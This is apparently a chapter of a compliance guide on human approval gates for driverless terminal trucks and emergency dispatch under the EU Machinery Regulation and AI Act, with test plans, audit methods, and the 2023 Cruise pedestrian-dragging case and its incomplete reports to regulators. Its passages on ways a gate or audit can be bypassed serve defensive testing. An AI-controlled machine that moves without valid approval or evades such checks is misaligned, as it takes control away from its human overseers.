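The manufacturer's risk assessment determines which of the requirements in Annex III apply. Two of the less obvious requirements for an approval gate are in the section on ergonomics. First, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is a good legal argument for having the approver answer requests instead of watching screens continuously. Second, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A request that shows only a line on a map would probably not meet this second requirement.

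For each requirement, the manufacturer needs a document that someone else can check, such as a calculation, a drawing or a test report. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A certificate from a suitable EU cybersecurity scheme can create the same presumption for the requirements on protection against tampering.

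The manufacturer must also design the machine so that users can test its safety functions, where applicable, and must supply any special equipment needed for the tests. Buyers should ask for this equipment before delivery because they will need it for acceptance tests and after every repair.

The gate counts as a production tool, and can stay out of the safety file, only if the truck would be safe without it. The regulation defines a safety function as one that fulfils a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. If the risk assessment relies on the gate to keep trucks out of a lane, the gate has a safety function and needs evidence of its reliability. Software that performs a safety function can also be a safety component in its own right if a company sells it separately.

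### When an independent body has to assess the machine

| Type of product | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety functions that depend on machine learning with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour (Annex I, Part A) | A notified body, always |
| Devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions (Annex I, Part B) | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise a notified body |
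| Machinery not listed in Annex I, including most trucks and robot arms | The manufacturer |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can ask it to examine a sample of the design, and must then make sure that production matches the sample. This option suits trucks built in series. The notified body can instead approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine an individual machine, which may be the best choice for a one-off robot cell.

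When Part A applies because of a learning system built into a machine, the notified body only has to assess that system. The manufacturer assesses everything else, so a certificate for the system that detects people may not cover the approval gate.

It is unclear whether a model that learned during development but stays frozen in use has "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading it doesn't, and the manufacturer could do its own assessment of a truck even if a neural network decides when to brake. The argument for a broader reading is that uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks is one of the regulation's grounds for putting a category in Part A, and freezing the model doesn't remove that uncertainty. A buyer can avoid the question by requiring an independent assessment in the contract.

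Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the machine's compliance, and fixes the CE marking to the machine. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the marking, so a buyer can see this on the machine. The manufacturer keeps the technical documentation for at least ten years and may have to give the authorities source code if they need it to check compliance. The regulation entitles buyers to the declaration and the instructions but not the full technical documentation, so an operator that wants to read the risk assessment should require access to it in the purchase contract.

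### Three certified tractors

In December 2026, the British company Oxa announced that a driverless terminal tractor had received one of the first certificates under the new regulation. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified the tractor as autonomous mobile machinery, according to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026). Oxa says the tractor is the first machine TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions, including perceiving the surroundings and avoiding collisions. TÜV SÜD also assessed the measures that protect the system from corruption.

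Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the complete vehicle, not just for its driving software. This helps a port, which might otherwise become the manufacturer. But Business Quarter points out that the certificate covers a specified configuration and that operators must still assess the risks at their own sites. A terminal should ask Oxa which software version the certificate covers, whether the permitted area can include an opposite lane, which commands a supervisor can send, and who assesses the next update. Oxa is already shipping tractors to Dubai, where EU law doesn't apply. The certificate is still useful evidence there, but it can't replace the local authority's approval.

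The word "certification" can describe much less than this. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported on a driverless tractor at a terminal near Tallinn. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work as an assessment of the tractor's safety and cybersecurity concept that prepared the way for "further steps towards CE conformity". The assessment was serious and included a hazard and risk analysis, but assessing a concept does not show that the finished tractor matches it. The Estonian Transport Administration had also approved the project.

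The Rotterdam tractors use software from Embotech, a Swiss company. EVMagz reports that Embotech's type-examination certificate covers functional and electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity for driverless work in gated industrial sites. According to Move It Magazine's *APM Terminals Expands Automated Tractor Fleet*, the first five tractors also went through validation in mixed traffic, narrow lanes and reverse parking. The newest five passed acceptance tests at the factory, then went through another set at the terminal. Other ports should also test in both places, since a factory can't reproduce a port's lighting, traffic or radio dead spots.

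### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use appears in the Act's own Annex III (which has nothing to do with Annex III of the Machinery Regulation). An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, changed the dates for both:

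| AI system | Where the requirements will be | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as ambulance dispatch | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a truck, robot or other machinery | Machinery Regulation, through rules that the Commission still has to write | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission will carry out the transfer to the Machinery Regulation, described earlier, through "delegated acts", detailed rules that it makes under powers given by a law. SRD Rechtsanwälte write that these rules must apply from 2 August 2028, whereas *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, treats that date as the deadline for adopting them. A manufacturer should plan for the rules to apply from 2 August 2028.

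The change was meant to spare machine builders from having to satisfy two overlapping laws about the same braking system. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the purpose as removing this overlap while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety. The Parliament had wanted to treat all product sectors this way, but the final law did so only for machinery. It passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

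One objection is that, for more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect, a driverless truck will have to meet that regulation's own rules on AI but not the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. A second objection, probably more serious for approval gates, is that the move may leave out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. According to Cuatrecasas, the requirements that will move are those in section 2 of the relevant chapter, which concern the system itself. The duties of organisations that use the system are in section 3 and include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Machinery Regulation places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, so a rule about who oversees the machine would not fit naturally in it. Workplace safety law still applies, but it varies between countries and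 rarely mentions AI.

The amendment also exempts existing designs until they change significantly. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. A supplier of dispatch software therefore has a reason to release a product in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements. The AI Act as passed in 2024 set a final compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which limits this problem for most emergency services.

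### Do ports, factories and dispatchers fall under Annex III?

Whether software is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act depends on what it is for, not on how dangerous the site is.

Ports are not on the list. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Truck traffic in a private yard is probably not "road traffic", though AI that controls signals on the public road outside the gate might be covered.

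Factories are not on the list either, but the employment entry includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. If a port or factory bought AI software to score its approvers by response time, that software could be high-risk under Annex III even though the AI that steers the machines is not.

Annex III covers AI for **emergency dispatch** that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical help, or sets priorities for sending them. It therefore covers software that decides which call gets the only available drone, while the drone's flight software stays under aviation law. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. This could exempt a program that copies a caller's address into a form, but not one that ranks the calls.

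A ground robot that closes a gas valve is a borderline case. If the gas company uses AI as a safety component in operating its network, the entry on gas supply applies. A fire service robot that turns one valve on an officer's orders is probably just machinery.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

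- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each action. Dispatch software could send a drone automatically and still comply, if a dispatcher understands why it did so and can recall the drone in time. An approval button alone doesn't satisfy Article 14. A dispatcher who sees "send drone 2 to call 418" but not the calls this would leave waiting can't interpret the recommendation, so being able to refuse it is of little use.

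The article's main weakness is that it requires abilities but sets no level of performance. A provider can document a screen, a training course and a stop button without measuring how many wrong recommendations dispatchers catch. An emergency service should ask for that figure anyway. For example, it could mix 50 recorded calls with deliberately wrong priorities into several hundred ordinary ones and count how many of the 50 the dispatchers correct.

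### The United States, Great Britain and Singapore

The **United States** has no general equivalent of CE marking for industrial robots or terminal trucks. The main duty falls on the employer, who must follow specific OSHA rules, such as those on lockout, and under federal law must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The standards for robots and driverless trucks are mostly voluntary, but OSHA can use them as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. A manufacturer that wants an independent assessment must arrange one itself. Osborne (2025), in *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment*, reports that the Colorado company Outrider had its system certified under a framework that TÜV SÜD wrote. Outrider says its fourteen safety mechanisms respond to more than 200,000 hazards. A buyer should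 ask how the company grouped and tested these hazards, because the total is little evidence of how safe the tractor is.

**Great Britain** requires both product conformity and workplace checks. Its 2008 machinery regulations came from the old EU directive, which has nothing like the new rules on supervisory functions. Employers must separately ensure that work equipment is suitable, maintained and inspected where necessary. Uncrewed Systems' *Oxa at the Port of Tyne* describes a March 2026 demonstration that included the port's quayside cranes and container stacks. Oxa ran it without special segregation or precautions beyond the port's normal ones. This made the trial more realistic than one in an empty yard, but it also made the port's own risk assessment more important.

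**Singapore** places duties on employers, those who control a workplace, and makers and suppliers of certain listed machinery. Employers must assess risks before work starts and review the assessment at least every three years, or sooner after an accident or a significant change. A new version of a truck's planner should count as such a change. IMDA's advice on human approval, mentioned earlier, is voluntary.

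In all three countries, an operator can make up for less extensive product rules by copying the EU requirements into its purchase contract. Without a pre-sale assessment to rely on, it may need to do more of the testing itself.

### An acceptance test for the gate

No certificate shows that a site's approval gate works with that site's rules, maps and radio network. The operator has to test this by trying to make the machine move without a valid approval.

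Suppose the gate lets an invalid attempt through with probability p. The chance of seeing no unapproved execution in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the rule used in earlier examples. With 3,000 clean trials, the operator can be 95% confident that the gate lets through fewer than 3/3,000, or 0.1%, of invalid attempts.

An invented test plan for the yard trucks might look like this:

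| What the testers do | Trials | Highest rate still possible if all are clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse the request | 500 | 0.6% |
| Let the request or its approval expire | 400 | 0.75% |
| Reuse an old approval, or present it to another truck | 500 | 0.6% |
| Change the path, map or software after approval | 600 | 0.5% |
| Cut the link just before or after approval | 500 | 0.6% |
| Crash and restart the gate software | 500 | 0.6% |
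| All together | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 0.1% figure is valid only for this mixture of conditions. Repeating an identical refusal 3,000 times would show very little, because software given the same input usually does the same thing. The test can also miss rare conditions. Suppose the gate fails 5% of the time when the link drops just as an approval arrives, and only three of the trials create this situation. The chance that all three are clean is 0.95³, or 86%, so the gate would probably pass. Testers should therefore look for awkward timings instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

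Even 0.1% may be too high. If a terminal has 30 refused, expired or otherwise invalid requests a day (another invented figure), it could have an unapproved execution about once a month. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million clean trials. A real truck would need almost three years at 30 seconds per trial, but a test bench running 100 trials a second would finish in under nine hours. The bench should include the truck's real motor controller, and the testers should repeat a few hundred trials with the complete truck in a closed yard. For actions that could kill, the site still needs safety functions that protect people if the gate fails.

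If a trial fails, the operator can't drop it from the results. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. After a repair, the count starts from zero. Repeating the test until it passes is no better, because a gate with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. The test report should therefore list every attempt.

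A gate that blocks everything would pass all of these tests, so the plan also needs tests with valid approvals, including several given at once and some that arrive just after the software restarts. Deng and colleagues found that software can lose approvals in similar situations. In every trial, testers should judge the result from the motor controller's log or by watching the truck, since the gate's record might show "refused" even though the truck moved.

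### Requirements, evidence and tests for the yard truck

The section numbers refer to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

| Requirement | Evidence | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truck protects people by itself, whatever a supervisor orders (3.3) | Risk assessment, and reliability calculations for the scanners and brakes | Approve a crossing, push a dummy into the lane and check that the truck stops in time |
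| A supervisor can only stop it, start it or move it to safety (3.2.4) | A list of every command the control room can send | Send other commands and check that nothing happens |
| Remote commands work only with a view of the area and working protection (3.2.4) | A map of camera coverage, including blind spots | Freeze a camera, then disable a scanner, and try to approve a movement each time |
| The truck doesn't operate without the supervisory function (3.2.4) | A stopping rule for each part of the route, accepted by the assessor | Cut the link while the truck is waiting, and again halfway through a crossing |
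| A self-evolving truck stays within its defined task and area (1.2.1) | A map of the permitted area, with an allowance for position error | Approve a path that crosses the boundary and check that the truck refuses it |
| A self-evolving truck communicates what it plans to do and why (1.1.6) | Screen designs and the results of trials with controllers | Show controllers 20 requests and ask what the truck will do next |
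| Nobody can tamper with safety software unnoticed (1.1.9) | A list of software versions and of every route to the motors | Try to install an altered version from a maintenance laptop |
| No gated movement starts without a valid approval (site rule) | Gate design and the full test report | At least 3,000 varied attempts, plus valid approvals that must go through |
| The site can use the truck safely (workplace law) | Site risk assessment, traffic plan and training records | Acceptance tests at the terminal, at night, in rain and in normal traffic |

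## Checking compliance in operation and after an accident

Acceptance tests show whether the gate worked before the trucks started. A year later the site has new software, new staff and different rules, so someone has to check the daily work records to confirm that machines still move only with approval. If somebody gets hurt, the authorities will want the same records, and the company has to decide what to tell them.

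### A periodic audit

The auditor should copy the motor controllers' logs directly from the machines, because an extract from the operator may already leave out awkward entries. The audit then has five steps:

1. Match every gated movement to an approval.
2. Match every refusal to no movement.
3. Check a sample of records for completeness.
4. Interview approvers.
5. Check that someone approved each change to the software and rules.

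For each start in the controllers' logs, the auditor looks for an approval that covers that machine and path, came before the start, and had neither expired nor been used. Comparing total starts with total approvals can miss faults, because the totals still match if one truck moves without approval and another never makes its approved move. In a hypothetical quarter, the controllers log 41,212 gated starts, and the auditor's software finds a valid approval for all but five. Two were maintenance runs with a signed permit, and two came from a truck whose clock was wrong. In the fifth case, a truck crossed a lane four seconds after its approval expired, which counts as an unapproved execution even though it caused no harm.

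For each refused, blocked or expired request, the auditor checks that the machine stayed still until its next valid approval. Deng and colleagues count a forbidden effect as a failure even if the software later reverses it. By the same rule, the gate has failed if a truck enters a lane after a refusal and then backs out.

Checking whether records are complete takes longer, so the auditor uses a random sample. If 1% of records are faulty, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record, whether the trail holds 20,000 records or 2 million. This is the smallest sample for which the chance that all n records are sound, 0.99ⁿ, is below 5%. At three minutes each, checking 299 records takes about 15 hours. If only one record in 1,000 is faulty, the same sample has just a 26% chance of including one, and the auditor would need 2,995 records to reach 95%.

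A random sample may also contain almost no refusals. If one record in 100 is a refusal or an expiry, 299 records will include about three. The auditor should therefore draw separate samples of approvals by a person, standing authorisations and denied actions, and do so after the quarter has ended so that nobody can tidy up the selected records beforehand. Two people should score some of the records independently, because they may disagree about matters such as whether a written reason is adequate. When Deng and colleagues had AI models rate the severity of failures, agreement between pairs of models was only about 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

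Interviews with approvers work best when they focus on a real record, and managers should not be in the room. The auditor can ask an approver what she looked at, whom she called and what would have happened if she had refused. The auditor should also ask whether colleagues share logins and whether anyone has pressed her to answer faster.

The last step can reveal a problem that the first one misses. Suppose someone deletes the rule that requires approval for the opposite lane. Trucks then cross without approval, and the matching software reports no problem because the rules no longer require approval for those crossings. The auditor should compare the rules and software versions that each machine ran with the list of approved changes, and check that nobody approved their own change. The site can run the first two steps every night, and the whole audit once a year and after any major update.

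### What to measure

| Measure | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unapproved executions | Faults in the gate, or ways round it | A movement that bypasses the controller's log does not count |
| Refusal rate | Bad proposals or overcautious approvers | A rate near zero can mean good proposals or inattentive approvers |
| Decision time, from opening to answer | Hurried decisions | A median of 25 seconds can hide one approver who takes four |
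| Expired requests | Too few approvers | The share falls if the site extends the time limit, although trucks wait longer |
| Repeat requests | A planner or a person trying again after a refusal | The software may treat a path half a metre to the left as a new request |
| Records missing fields | Faulty recording | Someone may fill every empty field with "n/a" |

Any of these measures becomes less reliable when a manager sets a target for it. For example, a target for fewer unapproved executions gives staff a reason to classify them as maintenance runs.

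Planting unsafe requests can help explain a low refusal rate. In an invented example, two terminals each refuse 0.2% of requests, and each plants 200 unsafe ones. Approvers catch 170 (85%) at the first terminal and 60 (30%) at the second. The first terminal's refusal rate is probably low because its proposals are good, and the second's because its approvers aren't checking.

The 85% is an estimate from a limited number of tests. Deng and colleagues use the Wilson formula to calculate a 95% interval for such results:

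(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 200 and z = 1.96, this is (0.860 ± 0.050) ÷ 1.019, or about 79% to 89%. The second terminal's interval is 24% to 37%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if ten approvers at the first terminal took 20 tests each, one who caught 17 would have an interval of 64% to 95%, which is too wide for ranking individuals.

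The average can also hide a serious weakness. The first terminal's approvers might catch the hazard in 98 of 100 tests with a person in plain view, but in only 72 of 100 tests where the hazard appears on a second camera. The second figure matters more because the truck's own scanner will usually detect a person in plain view. An expired test should not count as a catch, because nobody noticed the danger even though the truck would have stayed still.

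The site must also count how often approvers refuse safe requests, because an approver who refused everything would score 100% on planted requests. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, a baseline program that refused everything prevented all 100 forbidden effects but completed none of the 100 approved tasks.

### Who may demand the records

In the EU, a market surveillance authority checks whether products comply with the law. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers and importers to answer the authority's reasoned requests with all the information needed to demonstrate conformity, and to cooperate in removing any risk. These duties do not give the authority a general right to the decision records of a port that only uses the machine.

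National law gives labour inspectorates their powers, and these do apply to employers. In Britain, an inspector can demand any document needed for an investigation and require people to answer questions, although a court may not use those answers as evidence against the person who gave them. Under EU law, air accident investigators have immediate access to flight recorders and other relevant recordings, and marine investigators may copy recorded data about a ship, its voyage and the people involved. Both kinds of investigator aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so an approver may speak more openly to them than to the police.

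### Duties to report an incident

| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine endangers people and does not meet the EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer or importer | Immediately |
| A serious incident involves a high-risk AI system in the EU | Provider | 2 to 15 days |
| A worker dies in the United States | Employer, to OSHA | 8 hours |
| A US worker goes into hospital, or loses a limb or an eye | Employer, to OSHA | 24 hours |
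| A robotaxi crashes in the United States (the rule in October 2023) | Company, to the road safety regulator NHTSA | One day, with an update on the tenth |

The second row comes from *Article 73* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The law firm Jones Walker (2025) explains that the deadline depends on the type and severity of the incident. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect on systems such as ambulance dispatch until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

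The EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty probably won't cover terminal trucks, because few of the Act's provisions apply directly to machinery after the 2026 amendment. A site can still use the reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

None of these duties clearly covers a case where a machine acts without approval but hurts nobody. The site should still report each such case to the manufacturer, because other ports may be running the same software and the manufacturer can warn the authorities only about faults it knows of.

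### Reconstructing an accident from its logs

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. This is the accident mentioned earlier as an example of a dangerous fallback. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's cameras, motion sensors and software logs. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator. Times below are measured from when the car hit her.

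| Seconds | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane. The Cruise car is tracking both of them, at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres from the point of impact. After this moment, braking could no longer prevent the collision |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
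| 3.8 | The car is moving again, and its traction control reacts because she is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, which triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact. But an alert driver would have noticed it and not driven on without checking. Cruise's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject that position. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software never tracked them after the impact.

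An investigator who compared only the planner's decision with the car's movement would have found no fault, since the car did what the planner ordered. The important mismatch came earlier, between where the software estimated the pedestrian was and where the cameras showed her. A rule requiring a machine to stay put after any collision until a person has checked its camera images would probably have prevented the dragging.

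### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's video evidence, a 45-second recording from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system notified nobody until 6:28. More than 100 employees learned about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that staff had planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging.

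The written reports also left out the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the instructions called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. Company policy required two senior people to approve the draft, and one of them had discussed the dragging at a meeting that morning, but nobody discussed adding it to the report. For the ten-day report, the paralegal could decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, meaning no news of her condition, and the paralegal reported no updates at all. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November.

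CPUC's *Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC to Show Cause* (2023) describes a similar case involving California's Public Utilities Commission. On 3 October, a Cruise employee told the commission by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission asked for the video two days later and received the full version on 19 October. Cruise employees said the commission had earlier declined an offer to see it. The ruling says that leaving out essential facts can break the commission's rules even if nobody intends to mislead.

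NHTSA had the complete video on the first day, which supports Cruise's claim that it was not trying to hide the dragging. But a regulator may reasonably rely on a written account that is supposed to be complete, especially when it receives hundreds of crash reports and few of its officials have time to study each video.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended permission to operate without drivers |
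| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and regular reports for at least two years |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement |

CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of 15 days, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had offered $75,000, and CPUC had asked in an earlier ruling why it should not pay more. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its agreement with them.

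The fines total about $2.1 million. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million. Losing permission to operate was probably a heavier penalty than any of the fines.

After an accident, someone who has seen the machine's own log should write down every movement from the first detection to the final stop, and send that account with the video. The account should also state what the company does not yet know. The company should keep a list of which files it gave to whom. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. It also could not establish who had looked at the photographs of the scene, although it could establish who had opened the incident database.

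### Self-audit and independent audit

A site's own staff can check machine movements against approvals every night, and they know details an outsider would miss, such as which crane driver answers on which radio channel, but they also have reasons to be lenient with their employer.

Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and it criticised Cruise for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But General Motors was also its client, and Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm did not interview the regulators, and it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct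 or influence an investigation. The firm's account is good evidence of what happened, because it is detailed and often damaging to its clients, but it is weaker evidence of intent, because it relied mainly on Cruise's documents and employees' recollections. SFist reports that the state's regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

It makes sense for the site to do the nightly matching and an outsider to do the yearly audit. Checking three samples of 299 records takes about 45 hours, which a terminal with dozens of trucks can afford. The outsider should choose the records, collect the controllers' logs in person, and interview approvers alone. The findings should go to the workers' representatives and the insurer at the same time as the managers, because the audit is not independent if the operator can edit them first.

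### Blaming the approver

A complete audit trail records who approved each decision, so it may mainly help a company blame the approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car had filmed the safety driver looking away from the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

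A good approval log also records what the managers knew. Suppose a terminal handles 100,000 requests a year, one in 500 is unsafe, and tests with planted requests show that approvers catch 85% of unsafe ones. Approvers would then let through about 30 of the 200 unsafe requests each year. A company that has seen this figure and kept using the approval process has accepted about 30 misses a year. It can't fairly blame one of them on the approver alone, unless the approver did something unusual, such as lending out a login.

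This reply works only if the trail includes the test results, staffing levels and waiting times, and investigators can see them. The site's accident procedure should therefore require investigators to report on the rules, the screen and the workload before they judge anyone's conduct.
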